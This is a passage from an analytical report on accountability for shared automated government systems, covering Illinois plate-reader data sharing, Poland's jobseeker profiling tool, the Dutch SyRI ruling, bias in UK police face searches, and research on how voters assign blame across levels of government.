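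The size of each search also made it hard to supervise town by town. Records that police in Boulder, Colorado, released show CBP running at least 118 searches in a month, each across at least 6,315 local camera networks. Adams found that 14 Illinois agencies that publish their sharing partners listed 551 agencies outside the state, including some federal offices and a US Air Force base. An Illinois police chief can file a written declaration from each out-of-state department, but has no authority to inspect what that department's officers do with the data.

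In response, Evanston switched off its cameras and began to cancel its contract, and Flock objected that this broke the agreement. Oak Park also ended its contract, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*. Springfield kept its cameras and said it did not share plate data with federal agencies. Replacing Flock would not have solved the problem in Forest Park, where police had shared data with CBP through a different supplier, Motorola Solutions. Giannoulias's office found this within weeks, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

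Philip's *Elgin Community College told Flock to remove its cameras. Flock refused* describes how a college west of Chicago struggled to end its use of Flock's cameras. After immigration officers detained a student in a campus car park in September 2025, the college asked Flock to take down its six cameras, although it had found no federal access in its own logs. Flock refused within a day because it had not breached the contract. In December the college offered to pay for the remaining months and got no reply. Its staff covered the cameras with bin bags, which workers in an unmarked vehicle kept removing until the contract ran out in April 2026. At other public campuses in Illinois, public records showed dozens of immigration enforcement searches in 2025, and federal authorities made some of them directly.

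### The cameras in 2026

Federal agents no longer need their own access to plate-reader data if a local officer will search it for them. *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a claim by Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that immigration agents have obtained thousands of searches this way. He has seen searches whose stated reason was "hehehe". Flock replies that it is the only major supplier of plate readers without a contract with the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees both immigration agencies. Agents could still obtain searches through local officers without such a contract.

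In Virginia, an analyst from the ATF, the federal firearms agency, used the city of Richmond's Flock account to look for an immigrant in Illinois. Flock scans for searches of this kind and blocks them from reaching cameras in states that forbid them. But *Flock coverage roundup* (Miller, 2026) reports that Richmond acknowledged two searches with "ICE" in the query had reached Illinois data. Flock alerted Richmond to the breach, but only after the analyst had the data. Illinois can't discipline the analyst or order Richmond to change its passwords. In Canada, federal and provincial privacy commissioners can investigate a case together, but no official in Illinois has authority over both a local police department and a federal agency.

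Marlow told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that state laws like the one in Illinois have limited value, because Illinois law would not matter much if federal agents arrived with a judge's warrant or an administrative subpoena (Reed, 2026, *Congress probes Flock; Illinois immigration surveillance law may be moot*). The ACLU campaigns against Flock's cameras, so Marlow was conceding the weakness of a law his side supports. At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said Flock had acknowledged doing very little oversight of its customers' searches and relying on them to police themselves.

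*Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) lists the rules that Flock announced in August 2026 and that customers must adopt by 1 January 2027. An audit tool will lock out users with abnormal search patterns. Officers will have to link each search to a case number, with emergency exceptions subject to review. Customers will be able to choose the offences for which outside agencies may search their data. The standard storage period will fall from 30 days to seven. Deleting records sooner limits misuse even when every other check fails, because nobody can search a deleted record. The other changes still depend on police departments reviewing their own officers, and a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, which litigates against the cameras, called them "window dressing".

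HB 5151, a bill in the Illinois legislature, would add penalties. An injured person could claim at least $1,000 for a negligent violation and at least $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one. A town could sue a supplier for $10,000 per violation, with every search counted separately. The bill was in the rules committee by late September, according to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). Meanwhile, towns are deciding individually whether to keep their cameras. In October, trustees in the suburb of Riverside voted 4 to 2 not to renew their contract for two cameras, after one trustee pointed to searches of the village's data with the stated reason "LMAO". The cameras may keep running until May 2027.

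### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

In Poland the national rule itself was at fault. From 2014 to 2019, staff in job centres run by county governments sorted unemployed people with a rule-based scoring tool designed by the labour ministry. According to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights, a clerk asked questions shown on a screen, each answer or personal detail earned 0 to 8 points, and the total determined the person's category. The points measured a person's "distance from the labour market" and "job readiness", according to the study *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

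The first category was for people who were ready to work and needed little beyond job offers. The second was for people who needed more support, and they could get the widest range of help, including training. The third was for people the tool rated as far from employment, and they could not use most of the ordinary programmes. A person who wanted a training course could therefore lose access to one because of their score.

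The clerk could change the result. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found from official figures that clerks did so in only 0.58% of cases. Clerks may have agreed with the tool, but Panoptykon also pointed to a lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. The figure also excludes any clerks who adjusted an answer to get the category they thought was right. Niklas argues in *Profiling the unemployed* that the degree of automation depends above all on how staff use a system, and much less on what its designers assumed.

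Local clerks asked the questions, but the ministry decided how to score the answers. People had no right to learn how the tool worked or to challenge its result, as AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains. The published law described the three categories but not how people were sorted into them, and the ministry maintained that the algorithm was "not public information". Panoptykon obtained the interview questions through freedom of information requests, but it got the scoring rules only after winning in an administrative court in 2016.

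In the same year the national ombudsman challenged the rules in the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that reviews Polish legislation. The Polish Ombudsman (2016) argued that the rules for profiling belong in a statute because profiling processes personal data. The constitution protects privacy and allows the state to demand information about a person only on the basis of a statute. Parliament had authorised the profiling but let the minister specify the data in a regulation, which the minister could change without a vote in parliament.

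In June 2018, in a judgment on *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the Polish Constitutional Tribunal agreed with the ombudsman that the data the state uses to profile people must be set in statute. The ombudsman had also complained that the law gave people no adequate way to appeal against their category. The Tribunal did not strike down the profiling clause on that ground, but in a separate unanimous decision it told parliament and the minister about gaps in the procedure that they needed to close.

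The judges considered who had made the rule, but did not decide whether the scores were accurate or fair. The government could have copied the minister's list into a statute and kept using the tool. Instead, it scrapped the tool. Poland's national audit office had also criticised it by then, so the judgment was probably not the only reason.

### SyRI in the Netherlands

SyRI, short for "system risk indication" in Dutch, pooled national and municipal records to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. To use it, a municipality had to form a partnership with at least one other body, such as the tax authority or the employee insurance agency, and the partners then asked the national minister of social affairs to examine an area. A body called the Intelligence Bureau replaced names with codes, linked the partners' files and applied a risk model. Analysts at the ministry's labour inspectorate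 then examined the flagged records and prepared reports on people they considered worth investigating. The partners received those reports and decided what to do.

Several civil society groups sued the state, and the District Court of The Hague ruled on 5 February 2020. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to do it. But they held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. They found that it did not strike a fair balance between its benefits and its intrusion on privacy, chiefly because nobody outside the system could check it.

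The law allowed agencies to combine 17 categories of data, including taxes, property, debts, education and benefits. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to them. It told the court that SyRI compared data with fixed indicators and did not learn from examples, but the judges could not verify this without seeing the model. Whether SyRI used machine learning therefore remains uncertain.

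The law also did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data, so most could not know that they had something to challenge. The judges also found too little independent review before each project. Because agencies had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, the judges saw a risk that it would discriminate by linking low income or a migrant background to fraud without anyone noticing, though they did not find that this had happened.

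The court ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, and the state did not appeal. But the court refused to order the state to publish the risk model, and it did not decide whether SyRI made automated decisions of the kind that EU data protection law restricts.

### Joint controllership

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, places most duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor, such as a hosting company, follows the controller's instructions. Under Article 26, two or more bodies that decide the purposes and means together are joint controllers. They must agree openly on who does what, especially who informs people and who handles their requests, unless legislation already settles this. They must also make the essence of the arrangement available to the people concerned. Whatever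 they agree, a person can exercise data protection rights against each of them, which can help someone who does not know which government to ask.

The Polish tool was still in use when the GDPR took effect, and it looks like a good candidate for joint controllership. The ministry chose the questions and the points, and the county office interviewed people and used the results. If they were joint controllers, an unemployed woman could have asked her county office for her data and an explanation, and the office could not have just referred her to the ministry. It would have had to get the scoring rules from the ministry itself, so the two would have needed an arrangement in advance.

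The EU's Court of Justice has read joint control broadly. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), it held that a German training company was a joint controller with Facebook for the company's Facebook page, although the company never saw the visitors' personal data. By the same reasoning, a ministry that designs a questionnaire can be responsible even if it never opens a claimant's file. *Fashion ID* (2019) limited this responsibility. An online shop that placed Facebook's "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible for collecting and transmitting visitors' data but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. Of the four steps, a body can therefore be a joint controller for collection and sharing but not for reuse. A 2023 judgment about a Lithuanian Covid app added that bodies can be joint controllers even if they have never signed an arrangement.

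Joint controllers can also each owe full compensation for damage their processing causes. But Article 26 helps only people who know that a body has used their data, and most residents whose records went through SyRI did not. National law can also restrict people's rights for purposes such as detecting fraud. Police work falls under a separate EU directive, which has its own clause on joint controllers and would often cover a European town's plate readers. The plate-reader section of Illinois law has no comparable rule, and a driver there has no right to make the town, Flock and an outside agency answer the same request.

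### One shared rule or many local users

The Polish and Dutch cases support the claim that striking down a shared rule works better than pursuing each local user. In Poland, one application from the ombudsman ended the use of a tool in more than 300 county offices, and in the Netherlands, one lawsuit ended SyRI for every municipality. Suing a single Polish job centre would have meant challenging clerks who had not chosen the tool's questions. In Illinois, by contrast, the audit sampled 12 agencies out of hundreds, and each cancelled contract removes only one town's cameras, so a driver from Evanston still passes cameras in neighbouring towns.

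But in Illinois the shared rule protected people, and the trouble came from the people and the company that did not follow it, so striking it down would have made matters worse. The closest equivalent to a shared fault was in Flock's software, which treated federal users like any others until the company corrected it for all its customers at once. That fix did not stop local officers from running searches for federal agents, and the only way to detect those searches is to read each department's logs. Flock can also undo its own fix, whereas the Polish ministry could not restore its list of data without going to parliament.

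A court victory may not last either. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law on data sharing by partnerships of public bodies, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI" while it was a bill. It has different purposes and more safeguards than SyRI, but it again allows agencies to pool large amounts of personal data. The judgment also did not cover tools that cities acquired for themselves. Rotterdam ran its own machine-learning model until 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. It had also used SyRI but dropped it in 2019 after local opposition, which shows that local pressure can sometimes work before a court rules.

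Both challenges also benefited from courts that would review legislation without an identified victim. The Polish ombudsman could go straight to the Tribunal, and the Dutch groups could sue on behalf of the public. Where a court requires a specific victim, secrecy makes such a case much harder to start, because people have to know that a system flagged them. Two well-known successes are weak evidence of how often such challenges succeed, since failures attract less attention.

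The claim therefore holds best when a national rule is defective and local bodies have to apply it. Even then, the benefit is mostly for future cases. Poland's job centres went on profiling people for months after the judgment, and neither court identified the people who had missed a training course or been investigated because of the system. The records needed to find them were spread among the national and local offices that had shared the data.

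## What happens after a fault is found

A court judgment or a software repair may protect people from a system's future mistakes without helping those it has already harmed. Incident response includes both preventing further harm and helping those already affected, and its five steps have different requirements.

| Step | What officials have to do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that the system makes a particular kind of mistake | Test results, or complaints from many offices gathered in one place |
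| Tell | Inform the people at risk and the bodies that oversee the system | The findings, and permission to release them |
| Decide whether to stop | Switch the system off, restrict it, or keep it running during repairs | Authority over the system, and an estimate of what stopping would cost |
| Find the people harmed | Go back through past decisions and pick out the wrong ones | A list of everyone the system affected, and records of what happened to them |
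| Correct | Repair the system and put individual cases right | Money, a contract that allows changes, and authority over each decision |

A single agency may have the money, authority over the software, a list of the people affected and knowledge of individual mistakes. When several governments share a system, these tend to be split up. Whoever holds the contract has authority over the software, and whoever holds the budget has the money. The list is kept with the database, while the offices that deal with the public learn about individual mistakes.

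In the invented housing allowance example, the region would have a list of everyone the program had refused, but the payslips needed to tell wrong refusals from right ones would be in the towns' files. If someone had lost her home over a refusal, only her town would know.

An overseer can't press a government to stop using a system if nobody has told it about the fault, and the first body to find out is often the one that chose the system.

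### Searching the Police National Database

The Police National Database combines records from all 43 police forces in England and Wales, Police Scotland, and several other forces and agencies. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, provides it together with the National Police Chiefs' Council, through which the forces coordinate. It was set up after an inquiry into the 2002 murder of two schoolgirls in Soham recommended making local forces' intelligence visible nationally.

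The database contains about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. Forces have been able to search these by face for over a decade. An officer uploads an image of an unknown person, perhaps a still from a shop's security camera. The software scores how closely each stored photograph resembles the image and returns those that score above a set threshold. A trained operator reviews the results and passes any likely match to the investigating officer, who should find other evidence before acting on it. Police call this retrospective facial recognition because it works on images of past events, unlike the live cameras that scan passers-by. Forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software.

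Cognitec makes the software, which uses machine learning to score how alike two faces are. The Home Office bought the system and owns it, while the police force that runs a search follows up the result. The police chiefs' council has given orders about the threshold, so authority over the tool was already divided before anyone found a fault in it.

### What the laboratory tested

In the winter of 2023 the Home Office commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, while also working to increase the number of searches. Its own tests in 2022, after an update to the Cognitec facial recognition software the year before, had already found more false matches for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. They also found seven times as many correct matches. This account comes from Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates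 and the Guardian, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the new test. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, whom London's Metropolitan Police recruited from acting agencies and its young cadets. Each volunteer posed for custody-style portraits and for ordinary photographs indoors and outdoors, and almost all took selfies. For the database, the laboratory used about 180,000 real custody photographs, split evenly among Asian, Black and white women and men.

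The laboratory ran two sets of searches. In 3,513 of them, the database included the volunteer's own portrait, so the software should have found it. In another 3,914, the laboratory left that portrait out, so any match was false. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. A threshold matters mostly for people who are not in the database, because without one the software always returns somebody.

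The table gives the share of searches that returned a false match when the person was absent. Its last row gives the share that found the right person when they were present.

| Group in the search image | Threshold 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
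| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Everyone: false match | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Everyone: right person found | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for an absent Black woman returned a false match about one time in ten, and a search for an absent white woman about one time in a thousand. Wilding and Boffey therefore quote a figure of almost 100 times as many false matches for Black women. The gap is real, but the exact multiple is uncertain because it rests on about one false match in roughly 800 searches for white women. A second false match would have halved it. At the same threshold, the false match rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%).

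The threshold of 0.9 removed every false match in the test, but the software then missed some of the volunteers who were in the database. It found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers in the database, 91.3% of the white ones and 86.9% of the Black ones.

The person at risk from a false match is someone whose custody photograph resembles the search image, rather than the unknown person in it. Most of the false candidates came from the same demographic group as the person in the image. The laboratory also estimated the results if the search images had the same demographic mix as police arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, the overall rate of false matches then fell from 34% to 13%, largely because white men made up about 69% of arrests. But Black women, who made up about 1% of arrests, were 9% of the top false candidates. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for can affect these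 shares more than the algorithm's own bias does.

These rates don't carry over directly to police work. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test one, so each search covers far more strangers who might resemble the suspect. But the test photographs were sharp, and blurred security footage tends to get lower scores, which would keep some false matches under the threshold.

### Who learned of the bias, and when

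The policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026), in *Police*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, set out when the findings reached the Home Office and its ministers. Her dates, together with those from Wilding and Boffey and from the data regulator, give this sequence:

- **March 2024.** The laboratory shares its initial findings with the Home Office.
- **September 2024.** Police chiefs learn of the bias, and their council orders a higher threshold.
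- **October 2024.** Home Office ministers hear of the bias for the first time. The higher threshold ends about a month after it began, following complaints from forces.
- **April 2025.** The laboratory delivers its final report, which it updates for publication in October.
- **Late November 2025.** The data regulator learns of the bias.
- **4 December 2025.** The Home Office publishes the report.

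Ministers learned of the findings about seven months after their officials did. The government changed at the July 2024 general election, so the ministers in charge when the findings arrived apparently left office without knowing of them. Part of the delay is understandable. The March findings were a draft, which a ministry has good reason not to publish, and Jones wrote that officials went through them with the laboratory and discussed the risks with policing experts. But by September the police chiefs thought the evidence strong enough to change how every force's searches worked, and officials could have briefed a regulator on it in confidence.

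The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias in the facial recognition software only the week before it responded publicly. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was "disappointing" not to have known, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. She did not say that anyone had broken a rule by not telling the ICO. She also called the bias "historical", although forces were still using the software.

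Local overseers were in no better position. Police and crime commissioners, most of them directly elected, hold each area's chief constable to account. Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, wrote on behalf of the commissioners' national association that the failures "have been known for some time" but nobody had shared them with the affected communities or with leading organisations in the field. A commissioner in Bedfordshire could have asked her chief constable how many local searches had produced false matches, but she would first have had to know about the failures.

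The police inspectorate may not have known about the bias either. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in April 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to check images against the database before closing an investigation. By then the Home Office and police chiefs had known for months that the software was biased. If the inspectors also knew, they were recommending more use of it anyway. Forces ran more than 250,000 searches in 2024, and the monthly number later rose to about 25,000. They therefore ran between 400,000 and 500,000 searches from the end of March 2024 to publication, all but about a month's worth at the lower threshold.

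### The month with a higher threshold

The higher threshold cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%, according to police chiefs' council documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. The council acknowledged that the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias" across race, age and gender, but also recorded the forces' complaint that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit".

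The dispute depends on how many of the 10,500 searches a month that stopped producing a lead would have pointed to the right person. The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show this. If the number was 2,000, the police lost 2,000 identifications a month because of the higher threshold, but innocent people were spared an officer's attention in the other 8,500 searches. If it was 8,000, the change was a serious loss to victims of crime.

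In the laboratory's test, the strictest threshold still found the right person about 92% of the time, which suggests that raising the threshold would lose few correct matches. But the police lost three-quarters of their possible matches at a higher threshold. Poor images may explain part of the difference, since a correct match on a blurred face can score too low to pass. Many of the people police search for may also have no custody photograph, in which case a large share of the earlier matches were false. The Home Office and the forces could have separated these explanations by taking old searches that had led to a confirmed identification, rerunning them at the higher threshold, and counting how many still found the person. This would have required both the national search system and the local case files.

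Police forces had reason to value the tool. Retrospective facial recognition led to 127 arrests after the riots of summer 2024, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2025), a consultation paper published on the same day as the test results. Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the episode made him ask whether the tool helps police only when they accept its racial and gender bias.

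The way the decision was made is easier to criticise than its outcome. Police forces gained from extra leads and lost little from false ones beyond some officers' time. The people whose photographs were in the database bore the risk, and they did not know the decision was being discussed. The regulator and the local commissioners might have spoken for them, but they did not know about the discussions either.

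The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office did say that, at this threshold, the software returns a true match in over 99% of searches where one exists. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold is about 0.8 or lower, and the false match rate for Black women is around 10% or higher. In the year to March 2026, 74% of searches returned a possible match, according to police inspectorate figures reported in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. The rise from 56% could be due to a lower threshold, better images or a different way of counting.

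### Wrongful arrests

By November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database, according to the council's documents. This is limited reassurance, because the count depends on forces recognising and reporting such cases. An officer who arrests the wrong person and releases him the next day may see that as a normal part of an investigation. The arrested man may never learn that a face search produced his name, and so would have no reason to complain about the search.

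Arrest is also only one of the possible harms. Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, says live cameras wrongly identified him and police held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. His case involves different technology, but it shows what a count of wrongful arrests can miss, since officers did not arrest him. Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match in the national database.

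The figures of 14,000 and 3,500 do not fill this gap, because they count searches before an operator has reviewed the results, and one search can list several faces. Wilding and Boffey suggest that the half a million or more searches between 2018 and 2024 could have misidentified thousands of suspects. It is plausible that thousands of people were wrongly listed, but the number who became suspects depends on how many false matches operators and investigators rejected.

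### The argument that people check every match

The Home Office bases its defence on those human checks. Jones wrote that a match is "only ever one piece of intelligence" in a wider investigation, and that a trained user and an investigating officer must both look at every possible match. The Home Office adds that police must seek other evidence before they act, that these safeguards have always been in place, and that the software makes no decisions by itself. It also says police are confident that their training and procedures protect the public from the bias. The police chiefs' council supported an inspection and updated its equality assessments.

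This argument is reasonable as far as it goes. A person can often see at a glance that a candidate is too old or has differently shaped ears. If the checks catch nearly every false match, the bias mainly wastes staff time. But the laboratory left the operators out of its test, so its results neither support nor refute the defence. The operators' task is also unusually hard, because software has picked their candidates from 19 million photographs for looking like the suspect.

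Human checks would also leave much of the inequality in place, even if they worked equally well for everyone. In 10,000 searches for absent Black women and 10,000 for absent white women, at the 0.8 threshold and with the laboratory's error rates, the software would return a false match in about 990 of the first group and 10 of the second. If operators wrongly accepted one false match in 50 in both groups, about 20 searches for Black women would end with an innocent suspect, compared with an expected 0.2 for white women. The checks would cut both numbers by the same proportion, so the ratio between them would not change.

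The defence also involved little that was new. The Home Office reported that police had "reissued and promoted" existing guidance, which amounts to reminding operators of safeguards already in force when the laboratory found the bias. Inspectors later found that some investigators did not know the results were intelligence and not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage.

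### Who held the power and who held the knowledge

| Step | Who had the power to act | Who had the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The Home Office, which could pay for a test | The laboratory on error rates, and forces on mistakes in real cases |
| Tell | The Home Office and the police chiefs' council | The same two bodies |
| Decide whether to stop | The council over the threshold, the Home Office over the whole system, and each force over its own searches | The laboratory and the Home Office on the bias, and forces on the leads they would lose |
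| Find the people harmed | Each force, for its own cases | The Home Office on the number of searches, and forces on what officers did next |
| Correct | The Home Office for the software, and forces for individual cases | The laboratory and the supplier on the software, and forces on the cases |

The problem of many hands explains only some of this. The Home Office had the findings and was free to share them, so divided power does not excuse its slowness in telling the regulator. Having a national body in charge even helped detect the fault. An operator who rejects a false match sees one bad result, and no single force was likely to notice from its own searches that Black women were falsely matched too often. Measuring that pattern required a national budget and a controlled test.

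The decision about whether to stop was more divided. The council could change the threshold, but it represents the chiefs of the forces that wanted the leads back. The Home Office owned the system and could have insisted on the higher setting or switched off face searches. Each chief constable could have told local officers to stop searching. The council, the Home Office and the chief constables could each cite the others' power to act as a reason to do nothing. A force could also use the excuse Thompson examined, that someone else would have done it anyway, because a force that stopped alone would have lost leads while the others carried on.

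Finding the people harmed was hard for everyone. The Home Office can count searches by force, but the counts do not identify anyone. In the year to March 2024, the Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 searches, Greater Manchester Police 5,290 and Police Scotland 3,813, according to Home Office figures obtained by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, who oversees police use of biometric data in Scotland. To learn whether a false match led officers to someone's door, an investigator would have to read the case file at the force that ran the search. The person might live in another force's area, and a third force might have taken the photograph.

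Some of those people should not have been in the database. A former biometrics commissioner for England and Wales estimated that police there unlawfully hold "probably several million" custody images, Computer Weekly reports. People whose images are held unlawfully are also exposed to false matches, and those released without charge years ago have little reason to expect a call.

The government eventually asked the police inspectorate, with help from the Forensic Science Regulator, to look into whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspection was due to begin before the end of March 2026, two years after the first findings. Preston and colleagues accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but called this "more by luck than design". At that point nobody had searched nationally for such cases.

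Correcting the software was mainly up to the Home Office, because it held the contract. The version in use dated from 2020, and Cognitec had since updated it several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A force could not order a newer version of the national tool. The Home Office instead bought a different algorithm and had the laboratory test it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests on software from another company, Idemia, describes that software as intended for a new national face-matching service.

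This took longer than Michigan's four-month repair of Bridges, but Michigan only had to change a written rule. The owner of a face-matching model has to adjust the threshold, have someone retrain the model, or replace it. Police had already tried changing the threshold, by far the quickest option, and had given it up.

A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". In its own summary, the department said only that police can use it "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The old algorithm also had such settings, at least for false matches. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory found the differences between groups too small to be statistically significant, and at 0.9 there were no false matches. The new algorithm may well be better across all settings, but its fairness will still depend on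 the threshold police choose. In November 2026, while the inspectorate was still reporting bias, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised an independent watchdog. Unless the watchdog can see the threshold and learns when it changes, forces could again lower it without outsiders noticing.

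## Whom voters blame

Voters can hold a government to account through elections. To punish it for a faulty automated system, they have to notice the harm, work out which level of government caused it, and care enough to let it affect their vote.

Suppose the program in the invented housing allowance example wrongly refuses 2,000 people in a region with a million voters. Half of them realise that the refusal was a mistake, and half of those learn that the region owns the program. If one in five of those 500 people then stops voting for the region's governing party, the party loses 100 votes, or one in 10,000. Relatives, neighbours and newspaper readers could add to that number, but only if they also learn both facts and change their votes.

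British voters could not take the first step over bias in police face searches at the 2024 general election, because the Home Office published the findings more than a year later. The last step is also hard, because the care worker has only one vote for the regional assembly and must also use it to express her views on schools, roads and taxes. Most research on shared government deals with the middle step, in which voters work out which government was responsible.

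### Working out which government did it

Canada's federal and provincial governments share responsibility for much of public policy. Cutler (2004), in *Government Responsibility and Electoral Accountability in Federations*, suggested that voters who can't tell who is responsible might ignore the issue, punish both governments equally, or turn against the government out of frustration.

*Whodunnit?* (Cutler 2008) used surveys that questioned the same voters in Ontario and Saskatchewan around the 2003 provincial elections and the 2004 federal election. Voters described conditions in several policy areas, such as health care and the economy, and rated how responsible the federal and provincial governments were for them. They barely distinguished between the two governments, and their answers varied little across issues. People who followed politics closely did very slightly better, but only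 on issues where responsibility was clearer.

Voters sometimes do better. Cutler (2017), in *Political Conditions for Electoral Accountability in Federalism*, combined surveys across provincial and federal elections with an analysis of media coverage. He found that voters assign responsibility to the right level only when a government changes policy independently of the other level. A shared automated system seldom meets that condition. In the housing example, the region chose the program but used the ministry's money and data.

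When voters lack information, party loyalty can affect whom they blame. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Louisiana's officials blamed the federal government, and federal officials blamed the state. Malhotra and Kuo (2008), in *Attributing Blame*, asked people to rank seven public officials by how much blame they deserved for the deaths and damage. Some people saw each official's party, some saw the job title, and some saw both. Those who saw the party put more blame on officials of the opposite party, but information about an official's job and responsibilities reduced this effect. The survey covered a nationally representative sample of 397 American adults in May 2006, according to START (2006), a terrorism research consortium that lists the data. Three equal groups would have had about 130 people each, so the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences.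 Simmons (2019), in *Crisis and Confidence*, later built on the result about job information in a study of blame after police shootings.

León, Jurado and Garmendia Madariaga (2018), in *Passing the buck?*, looked for the same bias across Europe. They pooled surveys from the 2004, 2009 and 2014 European elections, covering 28 countries. Respondents named their country's most important problem and then said whether regional, national or European authorities mainly dealt with it. León and colleagues compared supporters of the prime minister's party with everyone else, about 48,000 people in all.

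In the four countries classed as federal (Austria, Belgium, Germany and Spain), government supporters who thought the economy had got worse were almost 50% more likely to name the regions. About 15% of all respondents in those countries named a region, and a 50% relative increase on that would be roughly 22%. Other voters in the federal countries showed no significant change, and neither did government supporters elsewhere. The shift was concentrated in regions governed by a different party, where government supporters could blame the regional government without blaming their own side.

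The comparison includes only four federal countries, so something peculiar to Spain or Belgium could account for much of the difference. The survey also asked who deals with a problem, which isn't quite the same as who caused it, and people tended to name the level that they wanted to handle it. One appendix table, limited to people who named an economic problem, shows the opposite pattern, but its column headings are probably swapped, since another table on the same people supports the main result. An experiment is also consistent with that result. Leon-Alfonso and Orriols (2019), in *Attributing responsibility in devolved contexts*, asked people in Scotland and Wales about the results of the National Health Service, which their own governments run. Party loyalty was the strongest bias in how they divided responsibility between those governments and the one in London.

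If the same holds for software, supporters of the national government would tend to blame the region for the care worker's refusal, and the region's supporters would tend to blame the ministry, so the ones who were right would be right by accident.

### How governments pass the blame

Politicians try to influence whom voters blame. *Whose fault is it really?* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2020) describes how, during the eurozone crisis, Greek politicians blamed the EU for the harsh terms of its rescue programmes, while EU officials blamed Greek politicians for the state of the country's finances.

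Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl (2019), in *Multilevel blame games*, argue that whom politicians blame depends on whom they prefer to accuse and on which accusations sound plausible. Politicians prefer to accuse another level of government, because they meet colleagues at their own level often and need their support. But few outsiders can follow how several governments made a policy together, so the public tends to associate it with whoever carries it out. Politicians at that level therefore find it harder to pass on the blame.

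To test this, they read 1,040 articles about three disputed EU migration policies, published in nine newspapers between 2010 and 2016. Frontex, an EU agency, carried out the border policy, and member states carried out the asylum system. The rules on EU citizens' welfare entitlements needed no active implementation. The articles contained 480 statements in which policymakers blamed someone. The table gives the share that blamed the EU level; the rest blamed member states.

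| Who cast the blame | Border control (EU agency carries it out) | Asylum (member states carry it out) | Welfare entitlements (no active implementation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member states | 77% of 65 statements | 20% of 228 | 87% of 55 |
| EU institutions | 36% of 47 | 7% of 59 | 4% of 26 |

Member states blamed the EU when an EU agency carried out the policy, and also when no one had to carry it out. When member states carried it out themselves, they mostly blamed one another, as when Austrian and German ministers accused Italy of letting refugees travel north. EU institutions blamed member states in all three cases, though less often over the policy that their own agency carried out.

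The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is modest. Nearly half of the statements come from governments arguing over asylum, and eight of the nine newspapers are from Austria, Germany, Ireland or the UK. Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl call the work a plausibility probe. They counted politicians' statements and did not measure whether readers believed them. They also note that within a country, party ties between levels of government may outweigh loyalty to one's own level. That matches the survey results from federal countries, where party supporters mostly blamed regions run by another party.

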